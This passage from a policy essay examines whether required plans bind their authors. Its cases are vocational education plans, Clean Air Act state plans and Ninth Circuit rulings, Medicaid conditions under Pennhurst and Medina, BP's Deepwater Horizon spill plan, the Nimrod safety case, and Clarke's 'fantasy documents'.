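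The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Office of Education, replied to the auditors in December 1974. It accepted their recommendations on planning and promised to propose legislation emphasising long-range planning. It also said it would try to evaluate more state and local programmes, but pointed out that the law assigned evaluation to the advisory councils and the state boards. GAO answered that the law made the Commissioner responsible too, and that visits by invitation were not enough.

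The department rejected the suggestion that federal money was failing to bring about change, citing rising enrolment, new school construction and state spending far above the required match. It also defended its oversight of how states distributed their grants, saying it reviewed the procedures in each state plan for assurance that they followed the law. The auditors had just found seven states whose plans contained that assurance but whose practices often did not match it. The department added that regional officers would continue to review what states actually did.

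### The 1976 amendments and the 1981 study

Congress revised the planning requirements again in October 1976 with *Public Law 94-482*. Foster (1981) reported in *Vocational Education Efforts Lack Focus, New Study Says* that the amendments required each state to write a comprehensive, coordinated plan that took account of changes in the labour market. States also had to evaluate whether their programmes were relevant to the demand for workers. The National Institute of Education, a federal research agency, then spent four years and $4 million studying the results.

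The institute found that the new planning rules had done some good but that their overall goal "remains to be realized". Planning by local agencies tended to be weak. The enforceable duties fell on the states, but local officials usually decided which courses to run, and most states "cannot even pretend to control local decisions on programs". This helps explain why the local agencies in the 1974 audit had never heard of the state plan. The states required local agencies to submit applications with plans of their own, but said in 1974 that they did little to verify them.

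The evaluation requirement produced more evaluations, but the institute considered the criteria "of dubious validity and reliability". The results mostly did not help officials improve courses or decide which ones the labour market needed. States also had trouble because Congress had given them conflicting aims. A poor district was supposed to use its federal money to bring ordinary courses up to the standard of richer districts, but also to spend a good part of it on new and improved programmes.

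The institute did find that federal requirements had changed what states did in some areas. It thought that without them, states would very probably not have spent even the modest sums they did on students who were disabled, disadvantaged or had limited English. This agrees with what state officials had said in 1974 about the minimum percentages. Henry David, who directed the study, told Congress that it should either provide more money or scale back its objectives. The institute recommended that future laws state more explicitly what results Congress wanted from the states.

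### A fixed share with a flexible definition

In 1984 Congress replaced the old programme with the first of a series of laws named after Carl D. Perkins. States now had to direct more than half of their basic grant to "economically depressed" areas. Each state set the criteria for these areas in its plan, and the Department of Education approved them.

GAO's *Vocational Education* (1989) shows how little a state could do and still meet the requirement. All six states GAO visited had met it. Pennsylvania, however, had based its criteria on the total number of low-income people in each county, so a populous county could qualify even if most of its people were well off. The county with the highest median family income in the state qualified and received $114 per vocational student, about twice as much as a poorer county that had not qualified. New Jersey used much narrower criteria, which covered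 fewer than 15% of its localities, and gave those places four times as much per student as the richer ones.

The department had approved the criteria without analysing where the money would go. For a substantive review, it would have needed only enrolment and funding figures, which GAO recommended it start collecting for this purpose. Officials could check "more than half", unlike "due consideration", but Pennsylvania had been able to choose the total against which the half was measured.

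GAO found that the 20 localities it visited were generally using the money appropriately. It could not tell whether the Act was achieving its main aims nationally, because the department had not yet developed the data system the law required.

### Performance targets

From 1990 Congress relied more on measured results. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 history and summary, *Carl D. Perkins Career and Technical Education Act of 2006*, describes the changes. The 1990 Act removed most of the money reserved for particular groups of students and required states to develop performance measures, such as the share of students who completed a programme or found a job. Under the 1998 Act, each state negotiated target levels with the Secretary of Education. A state could earn extra money by exceeding its targets and face sanctions for missing them.

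The 2006 Act set out six measures for high school programmes and five for programmes after high school. They included graduation, technical skills, job placement and the number of students training for work in which their sex was under-represented. A state had to reach at least 90% of its agreed target on every measure. If the target was for 80% of graduates to find work or continue their education, for example, the state failed when fewer than 72% did.

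A state that fell short first had to write and carry out an improvement plan. The Secretary could withhold money if the state did not carry out the plan, made no improvement in the plan's first year, or missed the 90% level on the same measure three years in a row. The Secretary could withhold only the money that the state kept for leadership and administration, which was at most about 15% of the grant because at least 85% had to go to local schools and colleges. The Secretary also had to spend any withheld money on helping the same state improve. These limits protected students from losing their courses because of a state's failure, but they also made the sanction mild. Local schools and colleges faced a harsher sanction, since the state could withhold all their funding if they repeatedly missed their own targets.

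The evidence that targets worked better than detailed plan contents is indirect. A national evaluation of the 1998 Act, completed in 2004, found that vocational courses raised most students' earnings in the short and medium term. It also found that high school vocational students did better academically than those of ten years earlier. But the courses might have raised earnings without any targets, and achievement could have improved for other reasons. None of the findings the Congressional Research Service lists compares states or periods with and without targets.

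Targets do make it possible for an official to recognise a failure. Anyone with the figures can tell whether 72% of graduates were placed, whereas it was hard to prove that a state had failed to give "due consideration" to job openings. States still have a reason to negotiate low targets and measure success generously, and the 2006 Act gave them some freedom over measurement. Congress tried to limit this by requiring the targets to promote continual improvement and take account of other states' targets.

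### What states wrote in 2008

States still had to file plans alongside their targets, and under the 2006 Act those plans also had to cover "programmes of study", sequences of courses that start in high school and lead to a college degree or a recognised vocational qualification. Every school or college receiving the money had to offer at least one. Lewis and Overman examined how the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and the Virgin Islands planned to meet this requirement.

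They developed a set of codes from five of the plans and had two people apply them separately to nine. The two coders agreed on 94.8% of the codes. One person then coded the other 44 plans. A third coder compared the assigned codes with passages from the plans and disagreed with 20 of 522, for 96.2% agreement. This second figure is weaker evidence of reliability because the third coder already knew which codes the others had chosen. Both checks suggest that the study describes the plans accurately, but they don't show whether the states carried out the plans.

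All the states wrote their plans from a federal guide that repeated the Act's description of a programme of study. Two-thirds of the plans left most of the programme development to local districts, usually with criteria or templates from the state. Most states intended to modify or expand what they already had. All but one of the plans described how schools would tell students about the programmes, and nearly all of those relied on existing channels such as handbooks, course catalogues and websites.

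The plans varied in how much they committed a state to do. Twenty-three did not address how many programmes each recipient had to offer, and 28 required one in the first year, the Act's minimum. Arkansas and Texas required three. Ohio went further, stating that all its state-approved high school vocational programmes would have an approved programme of study by the 2014 fiscal year. The Virgin Islands planned to convert at least a quarter of its vocational programmes each year and finish by 2012–13. Outsiders could check both commitments, which neither government had to make to receive its grant.

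Lewis and Overman thought the states had clearly written their plans to comply with the federal instructions and qualify for the money. They concluded that there was "no guarantee" that carrying out the plans would help more students move from high school to college or earn qualifications.

They did not criticise the states for staying close to existing practice. They thought a reform was more likely to succeed if it modified what schools already did, and that a programme developed locally had a better chance than one developed by the state. They did not test either claim, but the first is plausible, since teachers and administrators can begin work without building a new system. It also means that a plan full of familiar methods may still have substance. Ohio could have kept its existing courses and still had a lot of work to do linking each one to a college programme. A reviewer would have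 to know what the state was doing before to tell a modest improvement from existing practice under a new name.

Congress changed the planning rules again in 2018. According to the statutory text on FindLaw, plans now cover four years, and a state must publish its plan for at least 30 days of public comment before filing it. The filed plan must include an assurance that the state took the comments into account. After its first four-year plan, a state can send the Secretary annual revisions to the performance levels it has set for itself instead of writing a new plan.

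## Clean air and Medicaid plans, and who can enforce them

Congress left it to the Office of Education to enforce vocational plans by withholding money, but as of 1974 the Office had never done so. By contrast, a state's air pollution plan becomes federal law once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it, and either the agency or a local resident can then sue to enforce it. Medicaid plans are more like the vocational ones because they remain agreements between a state and the federal government. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not sue a state for breaking one particular condition of its Medicaid funding.

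### How a state's air plan becomes federal law

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on certain pollutants in outdoor air, and each state must submit a plan for meeting them. Where an area exceeds a limit, the state must choose measures, such as vehicle inspections or restrictions on wood fires, and use air quality modelling to show that they will bring the area within the limit by a deadline. Congress never required vocational plans to include such a demonstration. Because the state must argue that its plan will work, the EPA can review the substance of that argument. The plan must also provide for steady reductions until the deadline and include backup measures that start automatically if the area falls behind.

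In *Committee for a Better Arvin v. EPA* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described how a draft plan becomes law. The state gives public notice, holds hearings, adopts the plan and sends it to the EPA, which approves or rejects it in whole or in part. The Act gives the agency up to six months to check that the plan is complete and another year to decide. After approval, the state can change the plan only after another round of public comment and with the EPA's consent. The EPA may not consent to a change that would interfere with meeting the limits.

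The EPA can enforce an approved plan against polluters and state agencies. Residents can also enforce it by suing them in a federal district court, but only over an "emission standard or limitation", which includes the plan's binding measures. To challenge the EPA's approval of the plan, residents have to sue in an appeals court instead, normally within 60 days of the approval.

The Act also provides sanctions for a state that files no plan, files an inadequate one or does not carry out the one it has. After the EPA makes a formal finding, the state has 18 months to correct the problem. If it does not, the EPA must either block most federal highway grants for the area or make companies that build or enlarge major plants there cut two tons of pollution elsewhere for every ton they add. Six months later it must do both. If a state's plan is missing or inadequate, the EPA must also write a federal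 plan within two years, unless the state fixes the problem first.

A state can turn down a vocational grant and run its schools without the federal conditions, but if it refuses to write an air plan, federal officials will regulate its polluters. This prospect seems to have prompted California to act, since it submitted its 1994 smog plan "under threat of an EPA takeover", according to the Ninth Circuit's *El Comité v. Warmerdam* (2008).

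### A target for bus and train passengers

Residents can enforce only the commitments in a plan, and judges have had to decide which sentences are commitments. In 1982 the agencies responsible for air quality around San Francisco adopted a plan with a single page on increasing the use of public transport. It included estimates of how much pollution would fall if ridership rose 15%. Because federal funds were shrinking, the increase would come from running the existing system more productively. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission, which plans and finances transport in the region, had to support the transit operators' five-year plans, help carry them out with regional funds, consult the operators about a ridership target, and monitor the results.

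The commission later adopted a 15% increase in ridership as its target. By 1987 ridership had risen 6%, and in 2000–01 it was only about 12.5% above the starting level. Community and environmental groups sued, and a district judge ordered the commission to reach the target, which he put at 544.8 million boardings a year, by November 2006.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bayview Hunters Point v. MTC* (2004) reversed that order by two votes to one. Judge Clifton wrote that agreeing to set a target "is simply not the same as promising to attain that target", drawing on contract law's distinction between a promise and a prediction. He thought the drafters had good reason to choose the word "target", since the commission could not make people ride the bus. He also pointed out that the drafters had described a cheap measure, whereas the commission was now buying buses and extending rail lines to try to satisfy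 the district judge. The commission's only duties were the four steps on support, consultation, funding and monitoring.

Judge Thomas dissented. The Act requires plans to contain enforceable measures, and he doubted that anyone could ever violate a commitment to "consult", "seek to ensure" or "monitor". The EPA had given the plan credit for specific pollution reductions, and one of its regional directors had written in 1998 that the measure would be complete only when ridership had risen 15%. Thomas warned that agencies would learn to define their commitments "as vaguely as possible". The majority's reading creates that incentive, because a state can claim pollution reductions based on an optimistic forecast while committing only to steps such as consulting and monitoring.

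Clifton answered that the plan had a remedy for failed forecasts, a sentence stating that the commission "will adopt" additional measures within six months if transport emissions did not fall fast enough. Two groups had sued over that sentence in 1989, and a district court held the commission to it. In February 1990 the commission adopted 16 new measures. The commission had written both sentences in the plan, but only the one with a duty and a deadline required it to act when ridership fell short.

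### Pesticide rules "if necessary"

California's 1994 plan included a section on pesticides, which release vapours that help form smog. The state set a "goal" of cutting these emissions by a maximum of 20% from their 1990 level by 2005, and said it would introduce further rules "if necessary". An EPA official complained that the section lacked a firm deadline and figures for each area. In May 1995 the state sent a memorandum that committed it to adopt any rules it needed by 15 June 1997 and listed interim reductions for each area.

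In its proposed approval, the EPA described the memorandum as part of the plan. In June 1996, after the public comment period closed, California asked the agency to delete the table of interim reductions. The final rule, in January 1997, did not include the memorandum in its list of the documents the EPA was approving.

The following month a scientist in the state's pesticide department questioned how California had estimated its 1990 emissions and proposed using other data. The department switched to the new method. In April 1997 it decided that every area was meeting its interim goals, so it adopted no rules. Community groups sued, arguing that the state had changed the baseline to avoid regulating. A district judge ordered California to adopt rules by 2008.

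The Ninth Circuit threw out the case. Judge McKeown held that the memorandum did not bind the state because the final rule had omitted it, and that the plan's remaining text left new rules to the state's discretion. She called the baseline "a critical foundation" but held that it was not an emission limit, so residents could not sue over how the state calculated it. She did not decide whether the new data were better, and in a suit of this kind she could not decide whether the EPA had been wrong to approve such a loose plan.

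### Promises to make rules later

By 2007 California was relying on more explicit promises. In its plans for the San Joaquin Valley, which has some of the worst air in the country, state and local agencies committed to propose and adopt new measures by specific years and to cut total emissions by specific amounts. The plans did not name every measure, and a measure could fall short as long as total emissions fell by the promised amount. Community groups argued to the Ninth Circuit that these commitments were the same kind of promise as the 15% ridership target.

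Judge Gould disagreed, in a 2015 opinion that Judge Thomas joined. He reasoned that the agencies had used mandatory language, with amounts and dates, and had promised actions that government agencies can take, such as issuing rules, which did not depend on the public's habits. They could not release themselves from the promise, because any change needed the EPA's approval. The groups objected that only the agencies would know whether they had kept the promise. Gould replied that rulemaking records and public records requests would supply the evidence.

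The groups' stronger objection was that residents cannot sue until a promised date has passed, and by then it may be too late to clean the air by the legal deadline. Gould accepted the premise but held that residents still have a remedy, even if it comes late. They could sue over a broken commitment, but not over the state's failure to reach the air standard, which was for the EPA to address. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Medical Advocates for Healthy v. USEPA* that both the EPA and the public can enforce promises to cut total emissions.

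The groups did win on California's vehicle standards, which are stricter than the federal ones. The state's plans had counted the emission reductions from these standards but left out the standards themselves, and the EPA had approved this practice for years. Gould held that any measure a plan relies on must be in the plan, because otherwise neither the EPA nor residents could enforce it as part of the plan. He made an exception for measures too small to matter.

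The EPA also limits how much a plan can rely on promises. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2015) upheld the agency's acceptance of a promise that covered reductions of about 10% for three pollutants, partly because the state had other measures under way to fulfil it.

### A test for the sentences in a plan

All three disputes arose under one statute, and the judges did not combine their reasoning into a checklist. But it yields five questions that a reader can put to a sentence in any required plan, including an AI developer's safety framework:

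1. Is the sentence in the final document that the law makes binding? California's memorandum failed here.
2. Does it state that the author will do something? Words such as "target", "goal" and "if necessary" leave the author a choice.
3. Is the action within the author's control? Judges are more likely to read a figure as a forecast if it depends on what the public does.
4. Could an outsider tell, from records that outsiders can get, whether the author had done it by a stated date?
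5. Does the author need someone else's consent to change it?

A court could enforce the sentence if all five answers are yes and the law lets someone sue. Minnesota's 1917 promise about supervisors' visits to farm schools would probably have passed the five-question test, but the only remedy for breaking it was for the Federal Board to withhold money.

The test doesn't measure whether a commitment is worth keeping. The transportation commission could have held every required consultation without changing ridership.

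### Approved plans and polluted air

The EPA often takes longer than the Act allows. California submitted most of its 1994 smog plan in November and December of that year, and the EPA approved it in January 1997. The agency acted on the valley's 2007 ozone plan in March 2012 and on its 2008 plan for fine particles in November 2011, although California had revised both in the meantime. Both plans addressed air quality standards the EPA had set in 1997. In 2015, 18 years after the EPA set those standards, the court sent both plans back to the agency for reconsideration because of the missing vehicle standards.

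The Ninth Circuit noted in *Committee for a Better Arvin v. U.S. EPA* (2026) that the San Joaquin Valley, home to more than four million people, has repeatedly failed to meet federal air standards. The case was partly about backup measures for the same 1997 particle standard. The valley's failures do not show that air plans fail everywhere, because its bowl shape traps pollution, which makes the standards harder to meet, and because groups tend to sue where the air is worst.

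Earthjustice, whose lawyers brought the ridership case, stated in *Victory for Clean Air and Public Transit in SF Bay Area* that the Bay Area had exceeded federal ozone standards in 29 of the previous 30 years. The judges in that case, however, wrote that the region had met the ozone standard from 1990 to 1992. The two accounts may be compatible, because the standard then in force allowed about one day a year above the limit.

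The valley's backup measures show how hard it can be to make a state do more than it already does. Congress wanted every plan for a polluted area to include measures that would take effect automatically if progress stalled. Arizona listed measures that were already running, and the Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2016. California then offered one small new measure for the valley and relied on surplus reductions from its existing rules for the rest. In *Ass'n of Irritated Residents v. USEPA* (2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected that too, as a transparent attempt to get around the Arizona ruling.

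The EPA next told states that if they could not find enough backup measures, they could explain why more were not feasible. In 2023 California proposed stricter limits on wood burning, more dust control and more vehicle smog checks. Their cuts in nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles, fell well short of the EPA's benchmark even after the agency had lowered it. The EPA accepted California's explanation and approved the measures.

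In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled, again 2–1, that the EPA had no power to excuse the shortfall. Judge Mendoza reasoned that Congress had mentioned feasibility in several other parts of the Act and left it out of this one. He also cited a 1976 Supreme Court decision that an electricity company could not escape a state's air plan by arguing that compliance was impossible. The Supreme Court had reasoned that Congress meant the Act to force companies to develop new controls.

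Judge Bress, dissenting, thought the majority had left states to choose between infeasible measures and escalating sanctions. The EPA's feasibility analysis was 173 pages long, and his colleagues had not named any measure that it missed. In his view, backup measures only had to keep emissions falling while the state rewrote its plan.

An advantage of Mendoza's reading is that a state can't avoid a duty by documenting its difficulties. Bress's practical objection remains unanswered, because a court that rejects a weak measure cannot devise a better one. The outcome for the valley was also modest. The court told the EPA to reconsider but kept the existing approval in force, since cancelling it would have left the valley with no backup measures.

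### The contract reading in Pennhurst

Medicaid plans involve far more money than the vocational grants did. To join, a state files a plan that satisfies more than 80 conditions, and the federal government has historically paid about 57% of the programme's cost. If the state does not "comply substantially" with a condition, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can withhold some or all of the federal share. Medicaid has no citizen-suit provision like the one in the Clean Air Act, so patients who wanted to enforce a condition had to sue under other law.

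The Supreme Court's *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) made this difficult. Pennsylvania ran the Pennhurst institution for about 1,200 people with intellectual disabilities. A trial judge found, and nobody disputed, that staff often physically abused or drugged residents and that some residents had lost abilities while living there. The state received grants under a 1975 Act in which Congress declared that people with developmental disabilities "have a right to appropriate treatment" in the setting that least restricted their liberty. An appeals court held that residents could enforce that right.

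The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Rehnquist described such funding laws as "much in the nature of a contract", so a condition could bind Pennsylvania only if Congress had stated it unambiguously. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had clearly stated what a state must do to receive its grant. It had not done so in the passage on rights, and the cost of providing "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting was large and hard to predict. Rehnquist concluded that the passage expressed only a preference for certain kinds of care.

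As in the ruling on bus passengers, judges refused to read an aspiration as a promise. But Pennsylvania avoided enforcement because Congress's wording was vague, not because its own was. A state's grant plan can therefore be unenforceable because the state's commitments are vague or because the conditions in the statute it accepts are.

### Whether patients can enforce a Medicaid condition

One Medicaid condition is that patients may get care from any qualified provider willing to treat them. In July 2018 South Carolina removed Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid programme because the organisation also performs abortions. Planned Parenthood and Julie Edwards, a Medicaid patient who wanted to get all her gynaecological care at one of its clinics, sued under section 1983. This 1871 civil rights law lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. The lower courts ruled for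 the plaintiffs.

In *Medina*, the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that patients could not sue over the condition. It did not decide whether South Carolina had broken it. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a funding law gives individuals an enforceable right only if Congress uses clear language of rights, which it rarely does. Congress used such language for nursing home residents, who have "the right to choose a personal attending physician". The provider condition instead specifies what state plans must contain, which may benefit patients without giving them an enforceable right.

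Gorsuch found support in the rest of the statute. The condition is one of 87 requirements for state plans, and if it created a right to sue, many of the others would too. The Secretary can withhold money only when a state fails to comply "substantially", which suggested to Gorsuch that Congress was concerned with a state's overall performance, not with each patient. Congress also let states decide which felony convictions would disqualify a provider, and he thought it odd that it would grant patients a right and let states set its limits.

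The majority rejected several arguments for the patients. One was that Congress had modelled the condition on a Medicare provision entitled "Free choice by patient guaranteed", but Congress had left both "free choice" and "guarantee" out of the Medicaid text. The majority also gave no weight to evidence of what legislators had intended, because the test was what Congress had clearly told the states. It was not enough that the condition was mandatory and mentioned individuals, since states would then have to guess which of their obligations individuals could sue to enforce. The majority added that Congress could create a better remedy if patients needed one.

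Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. She thought Congress had made the right clear enough by requiring states to let "any individual eligible" for Medicaid choose among qualified providers. She argued that the majority had weakened one of the country's great civil rights laws and taken away patients' only meaningful way to enforce a right Congress had given them.

The practical dispute is whether the federal government will enforce this condition. Vladeck, who had helped write a brief for former federal health officials on the patients' side, argued in *166. Medina, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, and the Spending Clause* that it "both can't and won't." The majority said that the Court had already rejected the idea that cutting off funds is too drastic to be realistic, and that an excluded provider can appeal within the state's administrative system and then to the state's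 courts.

Vladeck's argument is stronger on this point. The federal government, now the only party that can enforce the condition in the ordinary way, had filed a brief supporting South Carolina. Even an administration that sided with the patients would have to threaten to withhold the money that pays for their care to enforce the condition.

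## The Gulf oil-spill plan and the Nimrod safety case

A vocational programme or an air pollution rule produces results every year, so auditors and judges can compare the plan with what its author did. A plan for a rare disaster may go untested for decades, which leaves officials little to judge it by except the document. BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico and the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft both satisfied the officials who accepted them, but neither was much use against the kind of disaster it was meant to address.

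### What BP had to show

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company that drills in federal waters must file a spill response plan with the offshore regulator, which in 2009 was the Minerals Management Service. The company had to demonstrate that it "can respond quickly and effectively whenever oil is discharged". It also had to describe a worst case, which for an exploratory well meant estimating the most oil an uncontrolled blowout could release in a day, listing the equipment that would deal with it, and explaining how the company would support a 30-day response. The equipment had to recover the oil only "to the maximum extent practicable", which the regulations defined as within the limits of available technology and of people working in bad weather.

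BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) covered its facilities across the Gulf. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*, a 2011 inquiry into how well companies and agencies had prepared, a Houston consultancy wrote the plan using a worst-case figure that BP supplied. BP's engineers then reviewed it. The worst case was a blowout releasing 250,000 barrels of oil a day. BP planned to rely mainly on skimmers, which collect oil from the water's surface, and the plan listed enough of them to recover almost 492,000 barrels a day. BP also planned to burn some of the oil and break some up with chemical dispersants.

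BP filed a separate exploration plan for its Macondo well, with a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Because this was lower than the regional figure, BP did not have to change its response plan.

### What the skimmers recovered

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was finishing the Macondo well, and eleven people died. Government scientists later estimated that oil escaped at 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 just before engineers capped the well on 15 July, for a total of about 4.9 million barrels. BP argued that these estimates were probably much too high. Even by the government's estimates, the spill was smaller than the worst case in BP's plan. The flow peaked at about a quarter of the plan's 250,000 barrels a day, and the total was less than the 7.5 million barrels that would escape in 30 days at that rate.

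Skimmers removed about 3% of the oil, or roughly 148,000 barrels, over the whole response. They were supposed to recover more than three times that much in a single day. Crews burned another 5% and dispersed 8% with chemicals. Capturing oil at the well itself removed the most, 17%, but engineers designed and built the devices for this after the blowout began. The regulations did not require plans to cover capturing oil at the seabed or drilling a relief well to stop the flow.

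Skimming suffered partly from bad luck, because ships crowded the site and responders kept a five-mile zone around the well clear for safety. But the Coast Guard reviewers also found that the standard skimmer ratings, which BP had added up to meet the requirement, were "highly inaccurate and unreliable" as a guide to how much oil the skimmers would recover.

In the clean air cases, judges enforced promises with amounts and dates. BP's assurance of 492,000 barrels a day was just as specific, but the figure was the rated capacity of its contractors' equipment. Only a large spill or a realistic trial could show whether the equipment would perform that well.

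### What the regulator checked

The Minerals Management Service first carried out a "completeness review", which amounts to a conformity review. It then looked more closely at key parts of the plan, including the worst case. But BP had left out the data and method behind the 250,000 figure, so a reviewer could not have checked it from the plan. The Macondo exploration plan had the same gap, and the regulator approved that too without asking for more information.

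The Coast Guard's reviewers concluded that BP's arrangements conformed to the regulations and, "from a planning standpoint", should have been adequate to contain the oil. This conclusion is more damaging to the regulations than to BP, because a company could satisfy them with equipment that would miss nearly all of the oil.

Few other people had a chance to object. In January 2011 the investigators whom President Obama had appointed, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reported that only the regulator had to approve spill plans. The regulator sent few of the Gulf plans to its own environmental office or to other agencies, and it withheld them from the public even after approving them. The Coast Guard could comment on any plan but had not commented on BP's, and many of its officers in prominent posts in the response had never seen BP's plan.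 The government's own plan for southeast Louisiana used a blowout scenario of 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, less than a tenth of BP's figure.

The Commission was blunter than the Coast Guard, writing that the response capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist". The ships and skimmers existed, but they could not do what the plans claimed.

BP's 582-page plan also listed walruses among the Gulf's "Sensitive Biological Resources", according to HuffPost's *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges*. Walruses live in and around the Arctic, so someone had evidently reused text from a plan for northern waters. PEER, a watchdog group for public employees who work on the environment, suggested that no regulator could have seriously examined the document. PEER's claim that BP's projections of the largest possible spill were "wildly optimistic" was weaker, since BP had overestimated the flow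 about fourfold.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author identifies what could go wrong, explains what prevents or limits each hazard, and points to the tests or records that support the explanation. British regulators have used safety cases for railways, nuclear sites and offshore platforms. A safety case should be harder to fake than a spill plan, because its author has to argue that the system is safe rather than just list equipment.

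The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years. The Ministry of Defence introduced its safety case regime only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, so the Nimrod's safety case had to justify a design from the 1960s. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it with a ministry project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

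On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Fuel leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees and caught fire in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died. The ministry appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

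BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had not properly dealt with the hazard that destroyed XV230. The safety case did not address the missing fire suppression system, although fuel and very hot pipes lay close together in the same bay. The review traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

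The ground and air crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that BAE handed over the supposedly completed document and obtained the sign-off during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. The review said this incident should have been a "wake up call", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

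The safety case did not cause the fire, but Haddon-Cave listed it as one of seven factors, along with the original design, a history of fuel leaks that people had come to accept, heavier use of an ageing fleet, and years of reorganisation and budget cuts at the ministry. He considered it the best opportunity to find the fatal hazard. That seems fair, since its purpose was to look for such hazards and finding this one required no new science.

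He also found that military safety cases in general were too long and obscure, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them in back offices, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Similar criticisms had come up at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector told the judge, Lord Cullen, that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

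### Clarke's fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have no real chance of working but serve as symbols of control. His examples included plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a melting nuclear reactor, and rebuilding society after a nuclear war. In each case, organisations had little or no experience of the event, so they could not know what would work, but they still had to persuade the public, and themselves, that they could manage the hazard. The planners need not be lying. Clarke writes that people present these fantasies "as real promises that can be kept". Guillén (2001), in a review for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, found the book well researched and balanced.

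A fantasy document can do more harm than a compliance contract because its author claims that they can control a danger, not just that they accept the other party's conditions. A regulator who believes skimmers will collect the oil has less reason to insist on better ways to prevent or stop a blowout.

Clarke's account fits the BP plan well, though inexperience only partly excuses it. Clean-up crews had used much the same skimmers, booms and dispersants after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The Commission noted that, after the Gulf spill, some industry representatives argued that no technology would ever collect more than a fraction of the oil. If they were right, a plan to collect twice the worst case was never credible, and the industry was in a good position to know that.

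The Nimrod case fits less well. The Air Force had decades of experience with the aircraft, including records of fuel leaks. The safety case was hollow because people took those decades as proof that nothing serious was wrong.

The usual objection to such accounts is that they draw only on plans that failed, because nobody holds an inquiry into a plan that was never needed. If thousands of plans contain similar mistakes and almost none ends in a catastrophe, the mistakes are weak evidence of danger. An investigator who already knows where a fire started will also find it easy to spot what the plan left out. Shell's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2010) for the Gulf credits its graphics to the consultancy behind BP's plan and introduces its opening "Quick Guide" in almost the same words as BP's. No blowout tested Shell's plan, and BP's may have been no worse than those of other operators in the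 Gulf.

As the objection says, accident inquiries cannot show how often faulty plans fail. To find that rate, researchers would have to grade a large sample of plans without knowing which ones had later met a disaster. But anyone who read the documents when officials accepted them could have found the walruses in BP's plan and the hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case. Clarke had also criticised oil-spill plans as a class eleven years before Macondo, when he could not have known which would fail.

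### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases as an aid to thinking. He called them "invaluable" when used properly, because they provide a structure for finding and reducing risks. The Nimrod safety case offers some support for this view, since the work produced a list of hazards which showed that the job was unfinished. A customer who had treated each open hazard as a reason to withhold acceptance would have learned something from the list.

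Haddon-Cave complained that people writing a safety case set out to prove that a system is safe, and so tend to work backwards from that conclusion. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, thought that because no system is absolutely safe, a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where further work is needed. Haddon-Cave was also wary of the large diagrams that engineers use to connect each safety claim to its evidence. He had seen some that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

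Some statistical evidence supports the wider approach. In a law review article on offshore regulation, Weaver cites figures showing that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked in offshore oil and gas were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The Commission thought different systems of regulation were the most likely explanation. Britain, for example, requires a safety case for every offshore installation. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other differences between the two regions. It also mostly reflects ordinary fatal accidents, which are far more common than blowouts.

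### What changed afterwards

After the spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar began splitting the Minerals Management Service into separate bureaus for leasing, safety enforcement and revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2010). Officials who enforced the safety rules would no longer work for the agency that leased the seabed and collected the revenue. Minutes of an April 2011 meeting, published by the new safety bureau (BSEE 2011), mention new requirements for containing blowouts, which the old rules had not covered.

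The Commission recommended that the Coast Guard and two environmental agencies also review and approve each spill plan, and that the regulator verify that the company could carry it out. It also recommended letting the public comment on each plan before approval and read it afterwards. The Coast Guard's reviewers asked for plans to include enough data for someone else to check the estimated flow. They suggested that companies file a confidential version for the government and a redacted one for the public.

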